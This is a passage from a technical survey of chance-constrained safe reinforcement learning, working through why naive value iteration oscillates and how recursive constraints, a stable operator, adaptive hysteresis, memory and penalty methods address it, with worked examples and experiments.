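They report no oscillation in their driving experiments. In a traffic simulator with 20 to 80 vehicles, averaged over ten training runs, their agent drove fast and kept to all its constraints at every step. The agent with the mask applied only at the end never changed lanes. This is decent evidence for filtering inside the update, but it hardly tests the loop, because the crash constraint relied on a separate planner that judged one action at a time and always counted driving straight on as safe. Only a comfort rule, at most two lane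 changes in ten seconds, depended on the agent's later behaviour. The program also took its targets from slowly updated copies of its networks, which would tend to smooth out any flipping. Lee and colleagues note that the examples in this paper don't show the instability.

### Related failures

Another family of filters ranks the objectives by importance. Thresholded lexicographic Q-learning, which goes back to Gábor and colleagues, treats all values above a threshold as equally good for the more important objective and uses the next objective to choose among the actions that meet it. *Urban Driving with Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Li and Czarnecki, 2018) adapts this method to city traffic and replaces the fixed threshold with a slack, so an action is acceptable if its value is close enough to that of the best action in the same state.

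Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, find the same circularity in these methods. The values and the set of acceptable actions depend on each other. The Bellman optimality equation does not hold, so the usual guarantee for Q-learning no longer applies.

In one maze, the agent's first objective is to reach a goal, and its second is to avoid bad tiles. The only reward for the first objective comes at the goal. Without discounting, every action passes the threshold because the agent could always go to the goal afterwards, so it can delay reaching the goal forever. With discounting, only the final step into the goal passes, so the agent ignores the bad tiles everywhere else.

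In the first of these failures, as in the two-state example, an action passes the test for a single use but the policy repeats it indefinitely. This failure doesn't cause oscillation, because the test assumes the best possible behaviour afterwards instead of the current policy's. In our example at θ = 0.85, such a test would give L a failure probability of 0.824 in every round, so the algorithm would settle on "always L", which is stable but unsafe.

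Tercan and Prabhu support the diagnosis but do not report the oscillation itself. Simple arithmetic is enough to show that it occurs, so an independent experiment isn't needed. It is much harder to say how often it affects practical systems, particularly if slow learning hides it.

In *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, Gan and Mandal (2026) find a similar difficulty in a related problem. They limit the expected discounted future cost after every history the agent can reach, and they allow policies with memory and randomisation. For each state, their operator keeps the set of value and cost pairs that the agent can obtain by combining an action with pairs still available in the next states, as long as the cost is within that state's limit. Applying this operator repeatedly from an arbitrary start may fail to converge or may end at a wrong fixed point. For example, assigning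 the empty set to every state always gives a fixed point.

Their operator, however, is monotone, meaning larger input sets never produce smaller output sets. If it starts from sets that contain every conceivable pair, each round can only remove pairs, and the sets shrink to the correct ones. The naive operator is not monotone. The failure probabilities for every action in s1 and s2 are higher under "always L" than under "always R", yet the algorithm chooses the safer policy when given the higher probabilities and the riskier policy when given the lower ones.

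## Which algorithms stop the oscillation, and what do they guarantee?

The naive method returns to L because it keeps no record that L failed the test one round earlier. Lee, Sedwards and Czarnecki proposed three remedies. Recursive constraints make every failed test permanent. The stable operator accepts only changes that add no risk. Adaptive hysteresis makes it harder for a rejected action to return than for an admitted one to stay. All three stop the oscillation in the two-state example, but only the stable operator has been proved to always settle, and the policy it settles on can earn much less reward than it could.

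### Banning an action for good

The simplest version of recursive constraints adds a permanent ban to policy iteration. If the algorithm starts from "always R" at θ = 0.85, it bans L in the second round, when L fails the test. The figure for L then falls back to 0.824, but L remains banned, so the policy stays at "always R".

This works because policy iteration computes exact probabilities before each test. But a learning program starts from arbitrary estimates. If its initial estimate for L were 0.95, it would ban L before the agent took a step, even at θ = 0.9, where L is the right action.

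Lee and colleagues therefore apply the bans over a growing horizon instead of over rounds of learning. They begin with P₁(s, a), the probability that action a leads to failure in the very next step. This number depends only on the environment, so no policy can distort it. For each horizon n from 1 to N, the algorithm then does the following:

1. It bans every action with Pₙ(s, a) > θ and keeps all earlier bans.
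2. It chooses a policy πₙ that takes the remaining action with the highest value in each state, or the action with the lowest Pₙ if none remains.
3. It looks one step further ahead with Pₙ₊₁(s, a) = Σ T(s′ | s, a) × Pₙ(s′, πₙ(s′)).

Only the failure probability has a limited horizon. The value still covers the whole future. By our calculation, the two-state example at θ = 0.85 runs as follows:

| Horizon n | Pₙ(s1, L) | Pₙ(s1, R) | Pₙ(s2, R) | Action in s1 |
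|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.700 | 0.300 | 0 | L |
| 2 | 0.700 | 0.300 | 0.490 | L |
| 3 | 0.847 | 0.643 | 0.490 | L |
| 4 | 0.847 | 0.643 | 0.593 | L |
| 5 | 0.878 | 0.715 | 0.593 | R (ban on L) |
| 6 | 0.878 | 0.715 | 0.501 | R |
| 9 | 0.837 | 0.619 | 0.455 | R |

The figure for L rises only at every other horizon because the agent takes two steps to return to s1. By horizon 9 it has dropped below 0.85 again. Without the ban, the algorithm would now choose L again, and the procedure would be naive value iteration.

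At θ = 0.9, the failure probability for L climbs towards 0.886 and never reaches θ, so the method keeps L. In this example, the method finds the right action at every threshold if N is large enough. With N = 4 and θ = 0.85, it would stop one step too early and return "always L". That policy meets the limit for the first four steps, but its failure probability over a whole episode is 0.886.

A danger that builds up slowly needs a longer horizon. The patrol robot with a 0.1% risk per shortcut exceeds its 1% limit only after eleven laps, so a designer who looked ten laps ahead would leave the shortcut in place. If the policy settles as the horizon grows, the estimates approach its true failure probabilities, and every state that still has an allowed action is safe.

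Until then the estimates are usually too high. Pₙ describes an agent that follows πₙ₋₁ after its next step, then πₙ₋₂, and so on back to π₁. Its later actions come from policies with fewer bans, so they tend to be riskier than the final policy's. An exact figure would require recomputing all the shorter horizons for every new policy, so Lee and colleagues accept some extra caution instead.

That caution can be expensive when bans are permanent. Suppose the agent starts in a new state w, with θ = 0.85. It can walk to s1, which costs 1 and carries a 5% risk of a fatal fall, or jump a gap, which costs 5, fails 70% of the time and otherwise ends the episode safely. At horizon 4, the estimate for walking is

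0.05 + 0.95 × 0.847 = 0.855

and the algorithm bans it. One step later it bans L in s1. Without L, walking has a failure probability of only 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.588 = 0.609, and its discounted cost is 3.69. Walking is now both safer and cheaper than jumping, but the agent has to jump.

### Accepting only changes that add no risk

*Uniformly constrained reinforcement learning* introduces a Bellman operator that avoids permanent bans. The operator uses the threshold θ only to decide which states count as safe. In a safe state, it picks the highest-value action among those permitted under the narrow definition, P(s, a) ≤ P(s), and breaks ties in favour of safety. In an unsafe state, it picks the action with the lowest failure probability and breaks ties in favour of value.

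| Threshold | Starting policy | What the operator finds in s1 | Final policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | Always R | Safe; L would raise the risk from 0.588 to 0.824 | Always R |
| 0.85 | Always L | Unsafe; R lowers the risk from 0.886 to 0.734 | Always R |
| 0.9 | Always R | Safe; L would raise the risk from 0.588 to 0.824 | Always R |
| 0.9 | Always L | Safe; L and R are both permitted, and L earns more | Always L |

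The operator gives the right answer at 0.85 from either starting policy. At 0.9, where "always L" is safe and worth −1.585, an agent that starts with "always R" never tries L and stays at −2.985. Recursive constraints do better here because the agent can adopt L temporarily and find out at the next test whether it is safe.

The proof that the operator settles has three steps. Let π be the current policy and π′ the next one, with failure probabilities P and P′. In every state, the action of π′ passes the one-step test

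Σ T(s′ | s, π′(s)) × P(s′) ≤ P(s)

This holds in safe states because the operator permits nothing else. It holds in unsafe states because the operator picks the minimum over all actions, and the action of π is one of them. Now write D(s) = P′(s) − P(s) for the change in failure probability. Since P′ obeys its own one-step equation, subtracting gives

D(s) ≤ Σ T(s′ | s, π′(s)) × D(s′)

We can apply this inequality again to each D(s′), repeating for n steps. D is zero in terminal states and at most 1 elsewhere, so D(s) is at most the probability that an episode under π′ is still running after n steps. Every episode ends eventually, so this probability shrinks to zero as n grows, and D(s) cannot be positive. The failure probability therefore never rises in any state, so safe states remain safe.

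A finite MDP has finitely many deterministic policies, so a failure probability that never rises must stop changing after finitely many rounds. From then on, the set of actions the operator chooses from in each state stays fixed, as in ordinary policy iteration. The values then never fall, so they must also stop changing after finitely many rounds.

With exact evaluation, stopping the program after any round gives a policy that is at least as safe in every state as the initial policy. Its value may be lower, because the operator may reduce reward to make an unsafe state safer.

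The fixed points fully meet the "least unsafe" requirement, and they have the best value among the actions permitted by the narrow definition. They meet Pareto optimality only in part. No change of action in a single state can improve the policy, but changing two states at once might. The delivery robot shows this under its 5% limit:

| Starting plan | Final plan | Discounted cost from u |
|---|---|---|
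| Wait at both roads | Wait at both roads | 11.90 |
| Hurry at u, wait at m | Hurry at u, wait at m | 2.82 |
| Wait at u, hurry at m | Wait at u, hurry at m | 10.95 |
| Hurry at both roads | Wait at u, hurry at m | 10.95 |

The operator finds the lower-cost plan, "hurry at u, wait at m", only if it starts there, because reaching it from "wait at u, hurry at m" would require switching both actions in the same round. Chang's method, which computes the permitted actions only once, also gets stuck at "wait at u, hurry at m".

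The tie-breaking rules hold only in comparison with some policies. In safe states, the fixed point is the safest of the policies that match its value in all safe states and the states they lead to, and that are no safer than it in unsafe states. The rule for unsafe states has a similar restriction. The proofs do not cover monotonicity in θ.

### Easier to stay than to return

A thermostat that switched a heater on and off at exactly 20 degrees would switch constantly, so thermostats use two temperatures. The heater might come on below 19 degrees, go off above 21, and stay as it is in between. Engineers call this hysteresis.

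*Uniformly constrained reinforcement learning* applies the idea to the safety test. The program marks each action in each state as admitted or rejected. In every round it compares P(s, a) with one of two limits:

- θ, if the action is currently admitted
- the smaller of θ and P(s), if the action is currently rejected.

An action that passes is admitted, and one that fails is rejected. An action is judged by the wide definition of a permitted action until it fails, and must then meet the narrow definition to be readmitted. The policy takes the admitted action with the highest value, or the least unsafe action if the program has rejected them all. The hysteresis is "adaptive" because the limit for readmission changes with the policy's own failure probability.

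Starting from "always R" with both actions admitted, the two-state example gives:

| θ | Round | Current policy | Test for L | Next policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 1 | Always R | 0.824 against 0.85: admitted | Always L |
| 0.85 | 2 | Always L | 0.886 against 0.85: rejected | Always R |
| 0.85 | 3 | Always R | 0.824 against 0.588: rejected | Always R |
| 0.9 | 1 | Always R | 0.824 against 0.9: admitted | Always L |
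| 0.9 | 2 | Always L | 0.886 against 0.9: admitted | Always L |

The algorithm settles on R at θ = 0.85 and on L at θ = 0.9, as it should. This result depends on the initial marks. If L began as rejected at θ = 0.9, it would have to get below 0.588 under "always R", so it would stay rejected.

A rejection can be undone, unlike a permanent ban. In the example with the extra state w, walking has a failure probability of 0.892 while the agent plays L in s1, so the program rejects walking and the agent jumps. The program also rejects L in the same round. Walking then has a failure probability of 0.609, below the 0.7 of jumping, and the program admits it again. This fits the overall finding in *Uniformly constrained reinforcement learning* that adaptive hysteresis learns less conservative policies than either the stable operator or recursive constraints.

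The convergence proof no longer applies with adaptive hysteresis, because the proof requires every change to pass the narrow test. Adaptive hysteresis deliberately admits actions that pass only the wide test, so failure probabilities can rise between rounds. The paper presents the method as a heuristic that is stable on the two-state example.

If adaptive hysteresis settles, so that neither the marks nor the policy change any more, the final policy is also a fixed point of the stable operator, apart from ties, and has the same guarantees. In a safe state, the program has admitted every action no riskier than the policy's, because all of them pass both limits. The policy's own action has the highest value among these, and also compared with the admitted actions that are riskier but still within θ. In an unsafe state, the program has rejected every action, and the policy takes the least unsafe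 one.

### Two harder cases

A method may stop oscillating but still settle on a bad policy. The delivery robot ends up with "wait at u, hurry at m" under recursive constraints and adaptive hysteresis (if it starts by waiting at both roads with every action admitted), as it did under the naive method. Neither remedy checks whether the robot could give up hurrying at m instead of at u.

This can even make a looser limit worse. If we lower the risk of hurrying at u from 4% to 3% and leave the rest as it was, both methods give the following plans:

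| Limit | Plan | Failure probability from u | Discounted cost from u |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5% | Hurry at u, wait at m | 3% | 2.84 |
| 5% | Wait at u, hurry at m | 4% | 10.95 |

At 3.5%, hurrying at m is too risky by itself, so the robot has room to hurry at u. At 5%, hurrying at m is allowed and uses up most of the allowance that u needs. The monotonicity requirement rules this out. In the Waterloo researchers' experiments, adaptive hysteresis behaved more monotonically than recursive constraints as the limit rose. We see no reason to doubt this tendency, but the robot example shows that it is not guaranteed.

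Hopeless states cause a different problem, because two of the remedies can still oscillate there. Imagine a car at a junction, some way from home, with an icy hill nearby and a limit of 0.45 on the probability of a crash. It has two choices in each place:

| Place | Action | Cost | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junction | Short road | 0 | Hill with probability 0.5, otherwise home |
| Junction | Long road | 1 | Hill with probability 0.1, otherwise home |
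| Hill | Coast | 0 | Crash with probability 0.5, otherwise back to the junction |
| Hill | Brake | 10 | Crash with probability 0.6, otherwise home |

On the hill, braking and coasting both exceed the limit whatever the car does elsewhere, so the car should choose the safer one. At the junction, both roads are always within the limit, so it should choose the one with the lower cost. Each choice changes the best option for the other, so the policy oscillates. If the car takes the short road, it is likely to see the hill again, which raises the risk of coasting to about 0.65 and makes braking safer. But braking has a high cost, so the long road now has the lower total cost, 1.95 against 4.75 with a discount factor of 0.95. If the car takes the long road, the risk of coasting falls to 0.53 and the car should coast. Coasting has no cost, so the short road is best again.

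Banning actions does not stop the oscillation, because the test results are the same in every round. Recursive constraints and adaptive hysteresis both cycle forever in this example. Lee and colleagues argue that recursive constraints must converge, since the set of allowed actions can only shrink, and once it stops shrinking the problem is an ordinary unconstrained one. That is correct if every state still has an allowed action. In a hopeless state, however, the agent minimises failure instead of maximising value, so the policy still combines two goals. The journal paper claims only that the set of allowed actions stops changing.

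Starting with the short road and coasting, the stable operator switches to braking, then to the long road, then back to coasting, where it settles. The failure probability from the junction falls from 0.333 to 0.300, then to 0.060 and finally to 0.053. The car cannot return to the short road because that would raise its risk.

We designed this example to make the methods fail, and do not know how often such cycles arise in practice. But the original goal requires a least unsafe action in states like this, so an engineer should check for such cycles before relying on either method.

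### The cliff grid world

The workshop paper's experiment uses a small grid world with a cliff. According to the slides, it has the same four states as the two-state example, but the agent can choose left, right, up or down in both s1 and s2. The agent moves in the chosen direction half the time and in a random direction otherwise. Lee and colleagues ran naive value iteration for 50 iterations and value iteration with recursive constraints for 15, with a horizon of 15, across the full range of thresholds.

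For thresholds between roughly 0.7 and 0.9, the naive method did not converge. It often reported a policy as safe when its true failure probability was above the limit. With recursive constraints, the reported and true probabilities agreed, and no oscillation or violations appeared.

The unstable range is much wider than the 0.824 to 0.886 of the two-state example. The formula for the size of the error predicts this if moves up or down leave the agent in place. The agent then often stays in s1 and repeats its action, so a test that covers only one use of L misses more of the risk. Assuming all four random directions are equally likely, we calculate an unstable range of 0.68 to 0.86.

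Recursive constraints take fewer iterations but are not necessarily faster, because each of the 15 iterations goes through all 15 horizons, so the program updates its tables 225 times. A later version finishes each horizon before starting the next, which avoids repeated work and lets the program store only the current table.

The experiment has only two decision states, so it checks whether the method works as intended but provides little evidence about larger problems. The workshop version also needs a model of the transition probabilities. The later version can use a standard learning method for each horizon, but it then has to solve N learning problems one after another, and an inaccurate estimate in any of them can still cause a permanent ban.

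### Cliff-Mountain-Car

*Uniformly constrained reinforcement learning* tests adaptive hysteresis on a harder problem, a version of Mountain Car with an imaginary cliff just beyond the top. Mountain Car is a standard reinforcement learning exercise in which a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth in a valley to climb out. In this version, the car reaches the goal if it arrives at a speed of 0.035 or less, and goes over the cliff if it arrives faster. Each step carries a penalty of 1, which favors reaching the goal quickly.

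The car starts at rest near the bottom of the valley and can push left, push right or do nothing. Its speed never exceeds 0.07. A push changes the speed by 0.001 per step, and random noise with a standard deviation of 0.0005 also changes it. The probability of going over the cliff must not exceed 0.3. The program trained for a million episodes of up to 10,000 steps each, taking a random action 10% of the time to explore.

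Position and speed are continuous, so the program cannot keep a separate entry for each state. It uses tile coding, which lays overlapping grids over the state space and describes a state by the cells it falls into. The program uses 64 grids of 8 × 8 cells, a total of 4,096 cells, and calculates each estimate by adding 64 learned weights. For each action, it learns to estimate the value, the failure probability and the hysteresis mark.

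The mark also has to change, because a sum of weights cannot be admitted or rejected outright. The mark becomes a number that moves towards 1 when the action passes its test and towards 0 when it fails, and the program treats the action as admitted while the number is above 0.5. At the initial learning rate of 0.0025, one update moves the mark by 64 × 0.0025 = 16% of the remaining distance. At the final rate, it moves the mark by only 1.6%, so a single bad estimate late in training cannot flip a mark that is well above or below 0.5.

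Every action passes the stricter test at first, even though all weights start at zero, because the estimated failure probabilities are also zero and every action therefore ties with the current policy. Four passes in a row in the same cell are enough to lift a mark above 0.5. The program thus begins by admitting nearly every action, which the two-state example needs at θ = 0.9.

The authors conclude that adaptive hysteresis works well with both dynamic programming and reinforcement learning, and can be adapted to function approximation. The car is a more convincing test than the grid world because its states are continuous and the program has to learn from experience. But the car problem has only two state variables and uses a linear approximation, and the stable operator's proof covers neither continuous states nor estimated probabilities. Q-learning with function approximation can diverge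 even without a safety limit.

The limit of 0.3 also makes learning easier than it would be in a real car. A policy at that limit goes over the cliff about 300,000 times in a million episodes, which gives the program plenty of failures to learn from. At a limit of 0.001, the program would have about 1,000 failures, spread over the whole state space.

The code is public, so other researchers can repeat the experiments. Few seem to have used the methods. Lee's publication list shows one citation for the workshop paper, though that count may be out of date. Later researchers with similar goals have used other methods. Zhou and colleagues, for example, also constrain every reachable state, but they adaptively reduce the emphasis on reward instead of filtering actions.

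In McMahan's algorithm, the agent carries a value demand from state to state. The algorithm can therefore compute the risk of an action without first knowing which policy the agent will follow later, so the two-state example cannot oscillate.

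## Does remembering the past make a chance constraint easier?

Suppose the agent in the two-state example remembers only whether it has already been in s1. It plays L on its first visit and R on every later one, so after its first move it behaves like "always R". As we saw earlier, playing L once and then always R gives a failure probability of 0.824 from s1 and a value of −1.851.

This policy is deterministic, stays within θ = 0.85 and has a far higher value from s1 than the −2.985 of "always R". It also does better than "always R" from s2 before the first visit to s1, with a failure probability of 0.7 × 0.824 = 0.576 and a value of −2.231. After that visit, the agent stays within the limit whatever happens, because its failure probabilities are those of "always R", 0.588 and 0.412. The best randomised policy reaches −1.736 from s1, so one bit of memory recovers about 91% of the value lost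 by ruling out randomisation.

Lee and colleagues define a policy as a map from states to actions, which excludes this one. We can include it by making two copies of each state, one for before the first visit to s1 and one for after. The policy is memoryless in this larger model. Adding information to the state so that the policy can depend on it is called state augmentation.

The patrol robot, with its 0.1% risk per shortcut and its 1% limit, gains even more from memory. Without memory it can never take the shortcut, but a lap counter lets it take the shortcut on only the first ten laps, which keeps its total failure probability just under the limit.

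### A counter instead of a bit

The agent can do better still if it counts further. We met a policy earlier that plays L, R, L, R, R on its first five visits to s1 and L from then on, which breaks the limit from the sixth visit. If the agent repeats the pattern of five instead, it stays within 0.85 forever:

| Visit to s1 | Failure probability if it plays L now | Action | Failure probability of the policy |
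|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 6, 11, … | 0.8491 | L | 0.849 |
| 2, 7, 12, … | 0.8757 | R | 0.710 |
| 3, 8, 13, … | 0.8367 | L | 0.837 |
| 4, 9, 14, … | 0.8504 | R | 0.651 |
| 5, 10, 15, … | 0.8783 | R | 0.716 |

The value from s1 is −1.752, which recovers almost 99% of the loss. At every count, the agent either plays L or would break the limit by playing it. No memoryless policy could satisfy this condition at θ = 0.85, so the naive algorithm had no fixed point.

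Naive value iteration kept moving among the five probabilities for L in the table. So its estimates were exact for an agent with a counter, and the error was returning a policy without one.

A single bit of memory would not make the algorithm converge. The bit never changes again once the agent has been in s1, so the agent then faces the original problem, and the algorithm again alternates between L and R unless the designer bans L there. Recording the time does make the algorithm converge when the number of steps is fixed, because the agent can never return to the same state at the same time.

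### Keeping track of a budget

Memory can increase the reward when the constraint is on the failure probability, but when the constraint limits accumulated cost, we need memory even to calculate the risk.

Suppose an electric car has seven units of charge and three legs to drive before it reaches a charger. On each leg, the country road uses two units. The motorway is 15 minutes faster and usually uses two units, but with probability 0.2 the car meets a jam and uses three. The probability of running out must not exceed 5%.

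Write q(k, b) for the probability of running out from the start of leg k with b units left. It obeys a one-step equation, just as P does:

country road: q(k, b) = q(k + 1, b − 2)
motorway: q(k, b) = 0.8 × q(k + 1, b − 2) + 0.2 × q(k + 1, b − 3)

with q = 1 as soon as b is negative, and q = 0 if the car finishes leg 3 with b at zero or more. Without b in the state, there is no such equation, since the risk on leg 3 depends on the jams before it.

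| What the plan may depend on | Plan | Probability of running out | Minutes saved on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leg | Motorway on two legs | 4% | 30 |
| Leg and charge | Motorway only if the car could still finish after a jam | 0 | 36.6 |
| Leg and charge | The same, but also motorway on leg 2 after a jam on leg 1 | 4% | about 40 |

Taking the motorway on all three legs is too risky, at 10.4%. Merely looking at the battery gauge makes the car both faster and safer than the best plan that ignores it. The last plan then spends some of the permitted risk. After a jam on leg 1 the car has four units, so

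q(2, 4) = 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.2
q(1, 7) = 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04

The car meets the 5% limit when it sets out, but if it starts leg 2 with four units, its risk is 20%.

### Fining the agent when the budget runs out

Knowing the remaining budget makes the risk computable, but the agent still has to weigh that risk against reward. *Reward Penalties on Augmented States for Solving Richly Constrained RL Effectively* (Jiang, Mai and colleagues, 2024) replaces the constraint with a penalty. The agent records its cost so far and receives the normal reward while it is within the budget. On the step that exceeds the budget, the method subtracts λ times the total cost up to that point from the reward, and on each later step it subtracts λ times that step's cost. The usual Lagrangian penalty applies to the cost of every episode, including those that stay within the budget.

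For a chance constraint, the natural version is a flat fine λ at the moment the agent exceeds the budget. The expected fine is then λ times the violation probability P, and it takes only a short argument to see that a large enough fine works. Let V* be the best value without any limit, and V₀ the best value among policies that never exceed the budget. The policy that is best under the fine does at least as well as the cautious one, which never pays, so

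V − λP ≥ V₀, and therefore P ≤ (V* − V₀) / λ

Jiang and colleagues use similar reasoning to prove their bound for expected costs. The bound requires that some policy never exceeds the budget, so it would not apply to the two-state example, where every policy fails from s1 with probability at least 0.588.

The bound can also be very cautious. In the car example, V* is 45 minutes saved and V₀ is 36.6, so a fine of 8.4 / 0.05 = 168 minutes is certain to be enough. With that fine, taking the motorway on leg 2 with four units left would add 0.2 × 168 ≈ 34 minutes in expected fines, so the car never does it and ends up with the plan that carries no risk.

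A small example in the paper shows a related weakness. An agent chooses among three routes. The first two each earn 8 at a cost of 5, and the third earns 3 at a cost of 3. The expected cost may be at most 4, and the agent must choose each route with a probability of at least 0.1. The Lagrangian penalty produces an acceptable policy at λ = 2.6 and the new fine does so at λ = 1.1, which Jiang and colleagues count as an advantage. But both produce the same policy, which takes the third route 80% of the time and earns 4.0 at an expected cost of 3.4 (the paper gives 3.8). Taking the third route half the time and the other two the rest of the time would earn 5.5 at an expected cost of exactly 4. Neither penalty produces this policy, because as λ rises, the best policy jumps from one that exceeds the cost limit to one that is too cautious.

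Jiang and colleagues built the fine into two standard deep learning algorithms. In simulated grid, driving and navigation tasks, one of their versions earned the highest reward among the methods that respected the limit. All these tests used expected costs or the average size of the overrun. They state a similar theorem for chance constraints but report no experiments, since they knew of no method to compare with. A designer would also have to tune λ. Their deep Q-learning version multiplies λ by 0.95, down to a floor, while recent episodes stay within the budget.

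### Safe so far

Many systems can leave the safe region and come back, like a drone that briefly enters forbidden airspace. To limit the probability that this ever happens, the agent needs a record of whether the system has ever left. Cordiano and colleagues use two such records. The first equals 1 as long as the system has never left the safe region and 0 from then on. The second equals 1 only at the step of the first exit.

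The second record sums to 1 over a whole run if the system ever leaves and to 0 otherwise, so its expected sum is the probability of leaving. Geibel and Wysotzki's cost for failing works the same way.

The state also includes the current discount factor, which starts at 1 and is multiplied by γ at every step, so the agent can use it as a clock. The agent needs one because, as we saw, discounting only the cost can make the best policy change over time.

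A limit on the probability of failure over unlimited time can hold only if the risk per step shrinks toward zero. With a constant 0.1% risk per step, a system has a 63% chance of failing within 1,000 steps and is certain to fail eventually. Cordiano and colleagues show that a safe system can stay safe without the assumption, common among engineers, that disturbances have a maximum size. If the expected squared distance from a target shrinks by a fixed factor at every step, the probability of leaving a region around the target shrinks at least as fast. The sum of these probabilities over all steps is then finite, and it is small if the system starts close enough to the target.

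The method finds a separate penalty for each starting state, and the agent keeps that penalty for the whole run. For s1 at θ = 0.85, the best policy near the right penalty switches between playing L on one visit and playing it on two. If the designer picks the safer of these, the agent follows the policy that opened this section. The method can't find the five-visit pattern, because no penalty makes it the best policy.

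In the experiment, a simple vehicle moved at constant speed towards a goal, with a rectangular obstacle in between and a 10% limit on the probability of hitting it. A neural network learned the penalised value offline. From one starting point, the vehicle using this network hit the obstacle in 4.5% of 200 runs, at an average cost of 528. A predictive controller, which replanned at every step against 25 sampled disturbances, hit it in 17% of runs, at a cost of 672. The predictive controller took 2.9 seconds per decision on average, compared with 0.01 seconds using the network.

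The learned controller stayed within the limit for 168 of 185 starting points. From 11 of the others, the vehicle hit the obstacle in 10% to 20% of runs, and from the remaining six, in up to 71%. Cordiano and colleagues attribute the violations to errors in the learned approximation, which their proofs do not cover, and suggest more training points near the obstacle.

### When failing is cheap

Once the vehicle in that experiment has hit the obstacle, the constraint no longer affects it, because violations after the first don't count. It then takes the path to the goal that minimizes the objective, straight through the obstacle. This is optimal as the problem is stated, but it would be absurd for a real vehicle.

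*Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (Schmid, Miller and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem for a fixed number of steps. A joint chance constraint limits the probability of leaving the safe region at any point in a run. The usual formulation minimises the average cost of all runs, including those that fail, so a controller can lower the average by keeping the cost of failed runs low. In the paper's example, a delivery robot must reach its target with probability 0.6. Under the usual formulation, it often stays near the start instead of making the delivery, because that uses hardly any energy.

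They propose to minimise the cost of the successful runs only. The agent also chooses which runs to count, and the successful runs it counts must make up at least a share α of all runs. It can therefore leave an expensive run out of the score without crashing it. If every successful run counted, the agent could improve its score by crashing whenever a run became expensive.

The paper's smallest example has a single decision between two actions. One costs nothing and always fails, and the other costs 1 and succeeds half the time. At α = 0.25, under the usual formulation, the agent tosses a fair coin to choose between them and succeeds in 25% of runs. Under the new formulation, the agent can always take the action that costs 1 and count half of its successes. It then succeeds in 50% of runs, and a successful run still costs 1.

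Under the new objective, R is the better first action in the two-state example. The example now has no discount, a cost of 1 per step, and a requirement that 15% of runs from s1 reach G. An agent that plays R first reaches G in two steps with probability 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, so it can meet the requirement using only the shortest possible runs. An agent that plays L first reaches G in two steps with probability 0.09 and has to make up the rest with longer runs. Under the old objective, playing L once looked better only because the agent fell into X sooner and stopped losing reward.

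Whether to count a run depends on its total cost, which can't be determined from the current state alone. Schmid and colleagues therefore add the cost so far to the state, make failure permanent, and add a final step in which the agent decides whether to count the run. They prove that the result is an ordinary constrained MDP and that a policy using only the time and the augmented state solves it. To compute such a policy, they assign a weight to success, solve the unconstrained problem for that weight, and adjust the weight by bisection. The final policy mixes the two policies computed for weights on either side of the correct one, so it is generally randomised.

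They tested the method on a simulated vehicle that had to reach a target within 15 steps in four environments:

| Environment | Successful runs, usual objective | Successful runs, new objective | Failed runs, usual objective | Failed runs, new objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 16.38 | 16.23 | 0.96 | 6.85 |
| Simple with a slit | 16.23 | 14.31 | 0.68 | 6.75 |
| Zigzag | 13.30 | 12.63 | 0.72 | 6.83 |
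| Balls | 9.21 | 7.04 | 0.73 | 4.10 |

The figures are average costs over 1,000 runs. Under the usual objective, failed runs cost less than 1 because the vehicle barely moved. Under the new objective, runs failed when the vehicle tried a risky short cut, and successful runs cost up to 24% less. A deep learning version took between 91 and 132 minutes to train, while solving the problem exactly on a grid took at most 110 seconds for one price. The deep learning version did worse than the grid in three of the four environments and never found the slit.

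A grid is itself an approximation of a continuous space. Schmid and colleagues prove that the true probability of success falls short of the computed one by at most

N × h × A × Δ

where N is the number of steps, h measures how sharply the transition probabilities change with the state, A is roughly the area of the safe region and Δ is the diameter of a cell. We estimate that this comes to several thousand for their own experiment, while any figure above 1 is meaningless for a probability. The evidence that their grid policies are safe enough therefore comes from the simulated runs.

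### When the transition probabilities are unknown

If an agent has to learn the transition probabilities from data, it could estimate the violation probability of each policy separately, but the number of policies grows exponentially with the number of states. Lu and Yi avoid this with a table they call a Bellman distributional certificate. Like the table for the electric car, it covers each combination of state, remaining budget and time, and it gives an upper bound on the risk for each.

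The cost in their setting is discounted over an infinite horizon, so they first make the table finite. They stop after enough steps that the remaining cost is negligible, and express the budget in small units. They round the starting budget down and every cost up, so a run that stays within the rounded budget also stays within the real one.

The program then draws the same number of samples for each action in each state and forms a set of transition probabilities that fit the data. In every step of the recursion it uses the worst probabilities in that set:

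q(s, b, t) = max over p of Σ p(s′) × q(s′, b − charge, t + 1)

If the sets contain the true probabilities, every entry is at least as high as the true risk. The same sets work for all budgets, times and policies, including a policy that the program chooses based on the data.

The number of samples this requires, apart from constants and logarithms, is

S × A × [ 1 / ((1 − γ)³ε²) + 1 / ((1 − γ)ρ²) ]

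for S states and A actions, where ε is the acceptable loss of value and ρ is a safety margin below the permitted violation probability. Lu and Yi also prove that no method for learning deterministic policies can need fewer in the worst case, again up to constants and logarithms. The first term is the same as for learning without any constraint. The other is the price of the chance constraint, and it becomes large when failures must be rare. At γ = 0.95 and ε = 0.1 the first term is 800,000. With a limit of 0.1%, ρ must be below 0.001, so the safety term is at least 20 million.

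These results concern only data. They assume a solver that finds the best policy in the table, although Lu and Yi show that finding the best deterministic policy is NP-hard even when transitions are known and deterministic. They also require each action to have only a few possible next states.

Rounding makes the method reject some acceptable policies. A policy whose cost always equals the budget satisfies the constraint but fails the rounded test. In the main experiment, the budget is 0.30, costs are rounded to units of 0.0015, and a run has 48 steps. Rounding can therefore add up to 48 × 0.0015 = 0.072 to the cost of a run, and the cut-off reduces the usable budget by another 0.005. A run that really costs 0.23 may count as a violation, so up to about a quarter of the budget can be lost. Smaller units reduce the loss but enlarge the table.

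In that experiment, a policy controls a battery in a small model of a power grid. The probability that line overloads exceed the budget must stay below 15%. With 1,000 samples per state and action, the program could not certify any policy and returned none. With 1,500 it returned a policy in 59 of 60 trials, and with 5,000 it found the best candidate in all 60. Every policy it returned met the limit under the true probabilities.

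The comparison method limited the expected cost tightly enough to imply the chance constraint. It needed 20,000 samples before it returned anything and never reached the best policy, though its final value was only 0.2% lower. In an artificial problem with eight decision states, the gap was larger, 4.40 against 3.91.

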